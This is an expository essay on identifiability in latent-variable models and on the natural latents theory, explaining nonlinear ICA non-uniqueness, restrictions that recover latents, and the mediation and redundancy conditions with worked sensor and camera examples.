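# Identifiability in causal representation learning and the uniqueness of natural latents

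## What does it mean to recover a hidden variable from data?

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Psychologists explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, and biologists explain the activity of thousands of genes by a smaller number of processes in the cell. Two such models can predict exactly the same observations with different latent variables, and it is then unclear which of those variables, if any, the observations support.

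Two theories address this problem. Identifiability theory comes from statistics, though machine learning researchers now do most of the work on it. Its theorems give conditions under which data determine the latent variables up to stated ambiguities. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents gives two conditions that make a latent variable unique up to relabelling.

### Two cameras in one room

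Suppose two cameras repeatedly photograph the same room at the same time. The pictures are the observables, X1 and X2, or X together. Nobody records where the chair stands, how bright the lamp is or what exposure each camera uses. These are the latents, Z.

A generative model describes how such pictures are produced. It draws values for the latents from a probability distribution P(Z), then computes the pictures from them, X = f(Z). The function f is called the mixing function because a single pixel depends on several latents at once. Here it represents the combined effect of light, geometry and lenses. Many models also add random noise to the result. Most of the theory assumes that f is injective, meaning that two different states of the room never give the same pair of pictures. Anyone who knew f could then invert it to recover the latents. In practice f is unknown, so a learner has to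 estimate f and P(Z) together from the pictures.

A model can match the pictures without recovering the hidden variables. One model may measure the chair's position along the walls and another along the diagonals of the floor. Each has its own mixing function, and both produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) distinguishes generation, which requires only the right distribution of observations, from understanding, which requires the right latents and the right mixing function f. Moran and Aragam note that generation has advanced remarkably without understanding.

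### Identifiability and its ambiguities

In the classical definition, a family of distributions is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of observations (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*). Identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to fit it, and the definition assumes unlimited data.

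In their coin example, the model is identifiable if its only parameter is the probability of heads, because enough tosses reveal that probability. The coin can be replaced with a computer program that draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a program with μ = 1 and σ = 1 prints "heads" exactly as often, on average, as one with μ = 2 and σ = 2, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

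Latent variable models rarely meet this strict standard, so Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define identifiability up to an equivalence relation. For latents the idea works as follows. Take two models from the same class, (f, P) and (f′, P′), that give the same distribution of X. A picture x has the latent value f⁻¹(x) under one model and f′⁻¹(x) under the other. The two sets of latents are therefore linked by

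Z′ = h(Z), where h = f′⁻¹ ∘ f.

The class is identifiable up to a set H of transformations if every h that can arise in this way belongs to H. A theorem is stronger when its H is smaller.

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) identifies the ambiguities of a model when its mixing functions are injective and share the same range. These ambiguities are exactly the transformations h that come from a pair of allowed mixing functions and carry one allowed latent distribution into another. A researcher can therefore reduce the ambiguities by restricting the mixing function, the latent distribution, or both.

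Four sets H recur in the literature, listed here roughly from tightest to loosest. In the formulas π is a reordering of the coordinates.

| What remains unknown | Relation between the latents | Result in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Order and linear scale | Z′ᵢ = aᵢ Z_π(i), with aᵢ ≠ 0 | The chair's distance from the wall, in an unknown unit and with an unknown sign |
| Order and element-wise rescaling | Z′ᵢ = gᵢ(Z_π(i)), with each gᵢ invertible | The lamp's brightness by itself, but perhaps on a logarithmic scale |
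| An invertible linear map | Z′ = AZ | Weighted sums of chair position, brightness and exposure |
| A block, up to any invertible function | Z′_B = h(Z_B) | The chair's two coordinates jointly, in some curved coordinate system, free of lamp and exposure |

Linear models can achieve the guarantee in the first row. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) calls it scale-permutation-identifiability and describes exact recovery as typically unattainable. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call the second row component-wise identifiability, and Moran and Aragam define "disentanglement" the same way. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the linear guarantee for a large family of models trained to discriminate between outputs, including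 models of text, images and audio. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, obtained block-identifiability from pairs of views. Their block is the content, meaning the latents that both views share, and excludes the style, which may differ between them.

The ranking is only rough because neither of the two middle rows contains the other. Cubing every coordinate is an element-wise rescaling but not a linear map, while replacing Z1 and Z2 with their sum and difference is a linear map that mixes the coordinates. The strength of a block guarantee also depends on the block's size. If the block contains every latent and f is injective, the guarantee is empty, because the raw picture is already an invertible function of all the latents and would count as a successful recovery.

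How much an ambiguity matters depends on how the latents will be used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy treat a task as a function of the model, the data and the inferred latents. The task is safe if its result is the same for every model that fits the data equally well. For example, rotating the latent space doesn't change the distance between two latent points, so it doesn't affect a task that uses only distances. But it can change the picture produced by shifting one particular coordinate.

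The order and scale of the latents are undetermined for a more basic reason. The latents have no inherent order, so swapping two of them, along with the corresponding inputs of f, leaves the pictures unchanged. If the chair's position is in metres in one model and centimetres in another, the second model's f can divide by a hundred first and produce identical pictures. With nonlinear mixing, any invertible rescaling g of a single coordinate also leaves the pictures unchanged, since f can begin by applying g⁻¹. The sign is arbitrary too, because nothing in a picture determines whether a horizontal coordinate should run from left to right or from right to left.

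A convention can remove ambiguities that data cannot. Factor analysis, the classical linear model with Gaussian latents, sets the variance of every latent to one in advance. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that rescaling is then no longer an ambiguity, because it would change the prescribed distribution. They also construct flexible nonlinear models with no ambiguity left, in one case by fixing the latent distributions beforehand and using data from distinct environments. This uniqueness is relative to the chosen distributions. Hyvärinen and colleagues likewise call unit variance a mere convention and hold that the real variance of the components remains unidentifiable.

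### Measuring dependence in bits

Natural latent theory uses information theory in place of coordinates and scales. Five notions are enough to follow it, and a coin illustrates each.

- **Conditional independence.** Two tosses of a coin with unknown bias are dependent, since heads on the first toss makes a bias towards heads more likely. Given the bias, they are independent.
- **Entropy**, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.
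- **Conditional entropy**, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If a friend calls out the result of a fair toss and gets it wrong one time in ten, about 0.47 bits remain.
- **Mutual information**, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The friend's call carries about 0.53 bits about the toss.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)), measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P. Treating the nine-in-ten coin as fair costs about 0.53 bits per toss.

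The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero exactly when Y is a function of X, and a small positive value means that X almost determines Y. KL divergence can similarly measure how close a distribution is to satisfying an independence condition, by comparing it with one that satisfies the condition exactly.

### Two different questions

Identifiability theory usually assumes that a true generator produced the data. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the data come from a model with true but unknown parameters, and that this model belongs to the class the learner searches. If the learner matches the distribution of the data, a theorem guarantees that the learned latents equal the true ones up to H. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that this requires a philosophical position in which the latents are objectively real and the model class contains the process that produced the data. This position is easier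 to accept when the latent is a chair in a room than when it is an "ability" behind test scores.

The formal definition compares any two models that agree on the data, so it does not require either model to be true. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches some latent part of the process that generated the data. A straight line fitted to curved data is identifiable only in the statistical sense, because with enough data every fit gives the same slope, even though the data did not come from a straight line.

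Nelson and colleagues also measured agreement between separately trained networks. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the diameter of the latent space when the researchers could only reorder coordinates, and 0.131 after they applied the best linear map. This is evidence of stability between runs, but it doesn't establish that either copy matches anything in the world.

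Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do not assume a true latent. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a generative model of the same observables. The agents agree on the distribution of X1 and X2, but their latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, may differ. Each latent is only required to mediate between the observables, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent given that latent under the agent's own model. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0 for every permitted Λ_B. Their answer is that her latent must also be redundant, meaning that each observable alone is enough to compute it.

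In the room, Alice's latent might be the arrangement of the furniture and the brightness of the lamp. Bob might track much more, including the dust on each lens. Alice needs only a guarantee that someone with Bob's latent could work out hers, so she doesn't have to recover his whole model.

Like statistical identifiability, Wentworth and Lorell's approach compares models that agree on the data, without appealing to a truth behind them. An identifiability theorem places both models in one class, with restrictions on the mixing function or the latent distribution. Wentworth and Lorell put no such restrictions on Bob's model, which may use any number of latents of any form. But they do require the agents to divide the world into the same separate observables, which many identifiability theorems don't require.

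### Where the questions came from

The word "identifiability" owes much to econometrics. Nelson and colleagues trace its structural sense to a 1950 paper by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who asked whether only one structure within a model could have generated the distribution of the observed variables. Factor analysis supplied the standard example of a model that isn't identifiable. If Z1 and Z2 are independent Gaussian variables with variance one, so are (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and (Z1 − Z2)/√2. The same holds for every other rotation, so the data give no basis for choosing one pair of factors over another.

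Linear independent component analysis (ICA) removed this obstacle by assuming that the latents are independent and not Gaussian. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than its parts are, so a method can recover the latents, up to order and scale, by searching for the combinations of observables that look least Gaussian. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and Pierre Comon's 1994 paper established it for ICA. Engineers can use ICA to separate signals mixed in recordings. The same assumptions no longer suffice when the mixing is nonlinear, so from the 2010s researchers added information such as the time of each observation.

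Causal representation learning drops the assumption that latents are independent. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) noted that most research on causality takes the causal variables as given, and proposed discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations such as pixels. In the room, daylight from a window might cause an automatic lamp to dim, which would make the two latents dependent. A learner must then recover both the latents and the causal graph between them, and Moran and Aragam stress that recovering one does not guarantee recovering the other. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) adds that changes across environments can identify both, provided the model restricts what may change.

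Work on natural latents starts from a more philosophical problem. Theories with radically different internal structures can make the same testable predictions, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising. They contrast this with the fact that people do manage to understand each other. Small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out most of the things a word could refer to.

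Wentworth had earlier developed this thought into a research programme on "natural abstractions". In a review on the forum LessWrong, Erik, Leon and Lawrence divide the programme's central hypothesis into two parts. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Different observers of a rotating gear may track its speed, its mass or its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of a single atom. The second is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information, which is the idea behind the redundancy condition. The reviewers compare the first part to the philosophical view that some categories follow the structure of nature, and they find the evidence from neural networks mixed. Separately trained image networks often develop similar features and circuits, but some features appear in one network and not in another.

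## Why is the data alone not enough to fix the hidden variables?

Nonlinear ICA assumes that the latents are independent and allows the mixing function to be any smooth, invertible function. When the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian latents are enough for identifiability. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that they are not enough when the mixing is nonlinear, because many different sets of independent latents then explain the same data perfectly. In the annotated list *Publications*, Hyvärinen calls the solution "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure.

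### Independent variables from any data

Put two light sensors in the room, one nearer the lamp and one nearer the window. Let Z1 be the brightness of the lamp and Z2 the daylight, both measured as deviations from their averages. Suppose they are independent standard Gaussians and the sensors read

X1 = (2Z1 + Z2)/√5 and X2 = (Z1 + 2Z2)/√5.

Each reading is then a standard Gaussian too, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. A learner sees only the readings. The mathematician Georges Darmois found a way, in the early 1950s, to make two independent variables out of any such pair:

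1. Replace X1 with its rank, Z′1 = F(X1), where F gives the share of readings that fall below a value. A rank of this kind is always uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace X2 with its rank among only those observations that have the same X1, so that Z′2 = F(X2 | X1). This rank is also uniform, whatever the value of X1.

Because the distribution of Z′2 is the same for every value of X1, Z′2 is independent of X1 and therefore of Z′1. The construction also loses no information, since X1 can be recovered from Z′1, and X2 can then be recovered from X1 and Z′2. This reverse calculation is itself a mixing function that maps the independent latents to X1 and X2 with exactly their original joint distribution. With more observables, the learner ranks each observable's value among the cases that have the same values for all earlier observables.

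For the two sensors the result has a simple form. Given X1, the second reading is Gaussian with mean 0.8 X1 and standard deviation 0.6, so Z′2 is the rank of (X2 − 0.8 X1)/0.6. In terms of the lamp and the daylight,

Z′1 is the rank of (2Z1 + Z2)/√5, and Z′2 is the rank of (2Z2 − Z1)/√5.

The new latents are independent, but each is a blend of lamp and daylight.

Starting the construction from the other sensor would give a different blend. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) adds that the construction produces independent variables even when the true latents are dependent, so finding independent latents is not evidence that they exist in the world.

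### Rotating the latents

Even knowing the true distribution of the latents would not be enough to identify them. It might rule out the Darmois latents, which are uniform, but a second construction changes the latents without changing their distribution. This construction extends the rotation that makes factor analysis unidentifiable. Rotating independent standard Gaussians preserves their joint density because that density depends only on the distance from the origin.

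Other distributions lack this symmetry, but they can be converted to Gaussians and back. Take two independent latents that are uniform between 0 and 1:

1. Convert each latent separately to a standard Gaussian by matching ranks. The value 0.9 becomes 1.28, and 0.5 becomes 0.
2. Rotate the pair by any angle.
3. Convert each coordinate back to a uniform variable.

Two independent latents, each uniform on [0, 1], can be mapped to standard Gaussians, rotated as a pair, and mapped back to uniform variables. The coordinates are independent after every step, and the last step restores the original distribution. For a rotation of 45 degrees, the combined map a leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) in place and sends (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the first latent changes both of the new ones.

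The new latents Z′ = a(Z) need a new mixing function, f′ = f ∘ a⁻¹, which undoes a and then applies f. So f′(Z′) = f(Z), and every observation stays the same. The set H of ambiguities therefore contains a different map for every angle, and nearly all of these maps mix the coordinates.

### Why linear mixing is different

Linear ICA does not allow the conversions in steps 1 and 3. Once the learner has standardised the data, only rotations and reflections remain, and these can be detected when the latents are non-Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform latents fill a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner and makes its coordinates dependent, because near the left or right corner the vertical coordinate must be close to the middle.

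Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of the general case. The log density of independent variables is a sum of terms with one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. Suppose an orthogonal matrix A mixes independent latents into variables that are also independent. Since the mixed derivatives are zero for these variables too, AᵀDA must be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the latents' log densities.

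For standard Gaussian latents, every diagonal entry of D equals −1, so AᵀDA is diagonal for any orthogonal A. For non-Gaussian latents, the diagonal entries of D all differ at some point, and AᵀDA can be diagonal there only if A at most reorders the coordinates and flips their signs. The proof still works if one latent is Gaussian, but a rotation can mix two Gaussian latents without changing their joint distribution.

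Non-Gaussianity does not help identify the latents when the mixing is nonlinear. As Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) note in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, a function applied to each latent separately can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one.

### The 12,000-model experiment

In the late 2010s, many machine learning researchers were trying to recover latents from images alone, a goal they called disentanglement. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) turns a picture into latent values and another (the decoder) turns those values back into a picture. Most methods added a penalty to the training objective, meant to make the latents independent.

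*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any independent latents with a density, infinitely many maps preserve the latent distribution and make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof uses the three steps above but replaces the simple rotation with a matrix that has no zero entries. A method given only pictures can't tell the original latents from the scrambled ones, so its output must be entangled with at least one of the two sets.

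They then tested six methods on seven image data sets. They trained each method on each data set at six penalty strengths, using 50 random seeds per strength to vary the starting point of training, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The data sets showed simple objects whose true factors, such as shape and position, were recorded, so the researchers could score how well each model had separated those factors.

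The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no clear relation to the scores. They also tried reusing settings that had scored best in another run. These did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the scoring method stayed the same, but in only 59.3% when the data set changed and 54.9% when both changed.

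The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, so it does not predict these numbers. Locatello and colleagues stress that real generators may have structure a method could exploit. The experiment is evidence that six methods of the time, all with the same network architecture, did not exploit such structure reliably. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scoring methods do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

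Most later research either adds information (such as labels, further views or interventions) or keeps the same data and restricts the model.

### Restricting the mixing function

The impossibility result applies when f can be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 paper already contained an identifiable version with a strongly restricted f. A useful restriction must exclude every f ∘ a⁻¹ in which a mixes the latents, while still allowing the true f. Data can refute a restriction if no model that obeys it fits, but can't confirm one, because the Darmois construction always gives an unrestricted model that fits just as well.

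One group of restrictions concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Its i-th column describes how the observation shifts when latent i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Three classes of function require these columns to be perpendicular:

- A **local isometry** has columns of length one, so it preserves small distances.
- A **conformal map** has columns of equal length at each point, so it preserves angles.
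- An **orthogonal coordinate transformation** can have columns of any length. The change from polar to ordinary coordinates is an example.

If the map from latents to observations is a local isometry, the problem reduces to linear ICA. When two such maps produce the same set of observations, the map h between their latents also preserves distances, so it can only rotate, reflect and shift. Independence of the latents then determines the rotation, provided that at most one latent is Gaussian. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Independence* that without a statistical assumption of this kind, the latents can be recovered only up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift.

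*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) extended the result to conformal maps. If there are three or more latents, and again at most one is Gaussian, the learner recovers them up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. With two latents, the proof needs a further condition, such as both having bounded ranges.

For orthogonal coordinate transformations, they proved only local identifiability. Roughly, the true solution cannot be gradually deformed into a false one, although false solutions may exist further away. Gresele and colleagues mention a case with two solutions. If x and y are independent standard Gaussians, then the distance from the origin and the direction are also independent. Both (x, y) and the polar coordinates therefore consist of independent latents with perpendicular Jacobian columns, and we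 cannot tell from the data which pair is the true one.

The weaker restriction that f preserve volume does not identify the latents even locally, according to Buchholz and colleagues. When the latents are uniform on a square, this is because any area-preserving map of the square to itself leaves them uniform.

Perpendicularity is easy to measure in a trained model. Gresele and colleagues use the average of

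Σ log ‖column i‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian. The columns of J are the edges of a slanted box and the determinant gives its volume. The volume equals the product of the edge lengths only when the edges are perpendicular, so the measure is zero in that case and positive otherwise. They proved that it is positive for every Darmois solution whenever at least two observables are dependent. In an experiment with 1,000 random mixing functions of two latents, all the Darmois solutions they trained had values clearly above zero. Adding the measure to the training objective also improved the recovery of the true latents.

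They expect perpendicular columns in nature because separate causes are not fine-tuned to each other, and two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The light sensors are an exception, because both lamp and daylight brighten both sensors. Their columns are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, which are far from perpendicular. Any two causes that only raise the readings and act on some of the same sensors will also have columns that are not perpendicular.

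### Sparse mixing

Zheng and colleagues restrict which latents affect which observables. Their main condition is that for every latent there is a group of observables that have only that latent in common. Suppose a glowing heater joins the lamp and the daylight, and three sensors respond as follows:

| Sensor | Lamp | Daylight | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
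| C | yes | no | yes |

Every sensor receives a mixture, but sensors A and C share only the lamp, A and B only the daylight, and B and C only the heater. The condition is weaker than the "anchor features" condition Moran and Aragam describe in linear factor analysis, which requires each latent to have at least two observables that depend on no other latent.

The learner then chooses the model with the fewest connections among those that fit. This rules out a rotation of the latents, which would typically connect each new latent to more observables. The theorem guarantees recovery of the latents up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear, function of each one separately. It requires as many observables as latents, independent latents, and a Jacobian that varies enough from place to place. In the linear case, given a similar technical condition, the same idea can separate even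 Gaussian latents, which methods that rely on non-Gaussianity cannot do.

A user can read the pattern of connections off the trained model and compare it with what is known about the system, such as which biological processes affect which genes. A single latent that affects every observed variable breaks the condition. If a camera's exposure affects every pixel, every group of pixels shares that latent, so no other latent can be the only one a group shares. Zheng and colleagues are more optimistic about images and interpret their experiments as suggesting that the conditions may hold in a number of practical cases.

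### Gaussian mixtures and piecewise affine functions

Bohdan Kivva and colleagues restricted both the latents and the mixing function in 2022. Their latents follow a mixture of Gaussians, a distribution made of several bell-shaped clusters, and the number of clusters need not be known. The mixing function f is injective and piecewise affine, so it consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation compute piecewise affine functions.

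Under these assumptions, the data determine the latents up to an affine map. Within one flat piece, the data look like part of a Gaussian mixture seen through an affine map, and even a small patch of a Gaussian mixture determines the whole mixture. The rotation trick fails because the conversions to a single Gaussian and back are curved rather than piecewise affine. Recovering the individual coordinates also requires that they be independent within each cluster and that their variances change by different ratios from one cluster to another.

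A ReLU decoder satisfies the condition on f by design, but the true generator may not. A good fit is only weak evidence that it does, since a function with enough affine pieces can approximate almost any curved one. A better test is to train several models separately and check whether their latents agree up to an affine map. Disagreement between models that fit equally well would be evidence against the assumptions, though agreement would not prove them.

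### Independence of mechanisms

The restrictions so far all combine a condition on f with a condition on the distribution of the latents. Matthes and colleagues drop the second. They define separate factors by how they act on the observation, so the factors can be statistically dependent, as causally related latents usually are. A factor can also have several coordinates, such as the position and colour of one object. They consider four conditions:

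- **Disjoint effects.** No pixel responds to more than one factor. Shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects violate this.
- **Overlapping effects without inclusion.** Two factors can affect some of the same pixels, but neither affects only pixels that the other also affects. An object visible solely through its reflection in another object violates this.
- **A sparsity gap.** The effects of small changes involve the fewest pixels when the coordinates follow the true factors. For factors with one coordinate each, this can fail only if more than half of the affected pixels are shared.
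- **No interaction.** In the simplest version, the picture is a sum of separate contributions from the factors, which generally excludes shadows and partly hidden objects.

In each case the theorem also requires that no factor can be split into smaller independent ones, and that the learned model obeys the same condition. Some of the conditions also need further technical assumptions. The learner then recovers every factor as a block, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible function within each one.

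The second condition excludes the Darmois solution. With two dependent sensors, Z′1 affects both readings and Z′2 affects only X2. Z′1 therefore affects every reading that Z′2 affects, which the condition forbids.

These conditions are easier to judge by eye than perpendicular columns, because anyone can look for shadows in a picture. They are harder to enforce, because the sparsity gap is intractable to optimise directly. Matthes and colleagues instead trained networks on synthetic data with a simpler penalty that discourages factors from sharing observation coordinates. The penalty worked well when the true factors overlapped slightly, but with larger overlaps training more often ended in a poor solution.

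### One observation or several

The Darmois and rotation constructions treat X as one undivided observation, so the new latents only have to reproduce the distribution of X as a whole. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the Darmois argument also assumes independent draws from a single distribution, so it doesn't use the order of observations in time or any auxiliary variable.

Dividing X into parts adds a further constraint, as the two cameras illustrate. Let C be the state of the room and let E1 and E2 be the cameras' exposures, all mutually independent. The pictures are X1 = f1(C, E1) and X2 = f2(C, E2), and each picture alone is enough to work out C. A rotation can blend C with E1 into a new latent C′ without changing the joint distribution of the pictures. But the second picture contains no information about E1, so a learner could not compute C′ from it. A learner who requires the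 latent to be computable from each picture separately would therefore reject C′ and keep C. The learner could still relabel C in any invertible way, so this requirement fixes C only as a block.

Sometimes no latent meets the requirement. The two light sensors have a correlation of 0.8, but only constants can be determined exactly from each reading alone. When a latent meets the requirement, the requirement can identify it where independence could not. Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem depends on this requirement because mediation alone also leaves many candidates.

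## What makes a natural latent unique?

Redundancy, the requirement that each picture alone reveals the latent, excludes any latent that includes one camera's exposure, but it leaves several candidates. In the two-camera room, the full arrangement of furniture and light satisfies it, but so does the fact that the lamp is on. Mediation also leaves several candidates, because a mediator can contain any amount of irrelevant detail. Redundancy sets an upper limit on what a latent can contain, and mediation sets a lower one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that at most one latent, up to relabelling, satisfies both conditions.

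### The two conditions

Let X1 and X2 be observables with finitely many possible values. The definitions use the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|Λ), the average information that X1 gives about X2 to someone who already knows Λ.

- A latent Λ **mediates** between X1 and X2 if P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) P(x2 | λ) for every value λ. Equivalently, I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.
- A latent Λ is **redundant** over X1 and X2 if there are functions f1 and f2 such that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Equivalently, H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0.

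A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. With more than two observables, mediation requires all of them to be independent given Λ, and redundancy requires each one alone to determine Λ.

For a small example, reduce each picture to one of four brightness levels. A camera reads level 1 or 2 when the lamp is off, and level 3 or 4 when it is on. The lamp is on half the time. Each camera's own exposure decides between the two levels, like the toss of a fair coin. The joint probabilities are then:

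| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The state of the lamp is a natural latent here. Either camera's reading reveals it, and once it is known, one reading doesn't help predict the other. A constant latent is redundant but doesn't mediate. The reading X1 mediates but isn't redundant, because the second camera's reading doesn't show whether X1 is 1 or 2.

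### Every mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redundant latent over the same observables, then Λ determines Λ′, so H(Λ′|Λ) = 0.

To see why, fix any value λ of the mediator. Given λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Both also equal Λ′, so they always agree. Suppose Λ′ could take two values, a and b. Then, by independence, there would be a positive probability that f1(X1) = a and f2(X2) = b, which contradicts the fact that they always agree. So each value of the mediator determines the value of Λ′.

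The same argument takes four steps in information theory:

1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;Λ′|Λ), because a variable's information about itself equals its whole uncertainty.
2. This equals I(f1(X1); f2(X2) | Λ), by redundancy.
3. This is at most I(X1;X2|Λ), because applying a function to a variable cannot add information about another variable.
4. I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0, by mediation.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead. They start from the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, attach one copy of Λ′ to X1 and another to X2, and then remove the observables. This leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, in which Λ mediates between Λ′ and itself. That is possible only if Λ determines Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls the rule for attaching a copy the "dangly bit" lemma. The lemma keeps track of errors, so the proof also shows that H(Λ′|Λ) stays small when the two conditions hold only approximately.

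The theorem needs at least two observables. With only one, there is no dependence to explain, so even a constant is a mediator, and a constant does not determine anything that varies.

When the two latents belong to different people's models, it is less obvious what it means for one to determine the other. Alice's latent is redundant, so it equals f1(X1). Bob's model also contains X1, so he can add her latent to his model by applying f1. The proof also gives a rule for translating a value of Bob's latent into a value of Alice's. Bob applies f1 to any value of X1 that is possible given his latent's value, and every choice gives the same result.

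### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

Three corollaries follow when a latent Λ is natural:

- Λ is redundant, so every mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator.
- Λ mediates, so it determines every redundant latent. This makes it the largest redundant latent.
- If Λ* is also natural, each of the two determines the other. They differ only in the names of their values.

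Here, "smallest" and "largest" describe which latents determine which others. Suppose the lamp had three settings (off, dim and bright), each with its own range of readings. Whether the lamp is off would still be a redundant latent, but it would not mediate, because it would not distinguish dim from bright. The natural latent would be the setting itself.

The observables also determine a natural latent's entropy, which equals their mutual information. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) notes that a variable determined by each observable alone mediates between them exactly when this equality holds. Since X1 determines Λ, I(X1;X2) splits into I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ). Redundancy makes the first term equal to H(Λ), and mediation makes the second zero. In the table above, both the lamp's entropy and the mutual information are 1 bit.

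Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why many different systems might represent natural latents. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend on any single input has a reason to track redundant information. These are their intuitive expectations, and the theorem doesn't establish that any particular system will behave this way.

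### Why the guarantee requires redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: if Alice's latent Λ_A mediates, and every mediator Bob might use determines it, then Λ_A is natural.

The proof uses two mediators that are always available, X1 and X2. X1 mediates between X1 and X2 because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. Bob could therefore use X1 as his latent, with a model that draws the first picture and then generates the second from it. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, X1 must determine Λ_A. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine Λ_A as well. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

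The argument depends on the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator. Every mediator determines a constant latent, for example, but a constant latent is natural only when the observables are already independent. Without that assumption, the argument proves only that a latent is redundant if and only if every mediator determines it.

The converse depends on allowing Bob to use an entire picture as his explanation of the pictures, which may seem an unlikely choice. Wentworth and Lorell state the converse for the case without further constraints. If Bob had to choose from a narrower class that excluded X1 and X2, Alice might be able to translate some latents that are not redundant.

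### What redundancy gives by itself

Observables with finitely many values always have a largest redundant latent, even when they have no natural latent. This largest redundant latent is known as the common part of X1 and X2, and Peter Gács and János Körner studied it in 1973.

We can find the common part of X1 and X2 by drawing a graph with a dot for every value of X1 and every value of X2, and a line between any two values that can occur together. A redundant latent must have the same value at both ends of every line, since f1(x1) = f2(x2) for any pair that can occur. It therefore has a single value throughout each connected component, meaning each set of dots linked by some path. The label of the component is itself redundant, because each value of X1 or X2 belongs to exactly one component. So this label is the common part, and it determines every other redundant latent.

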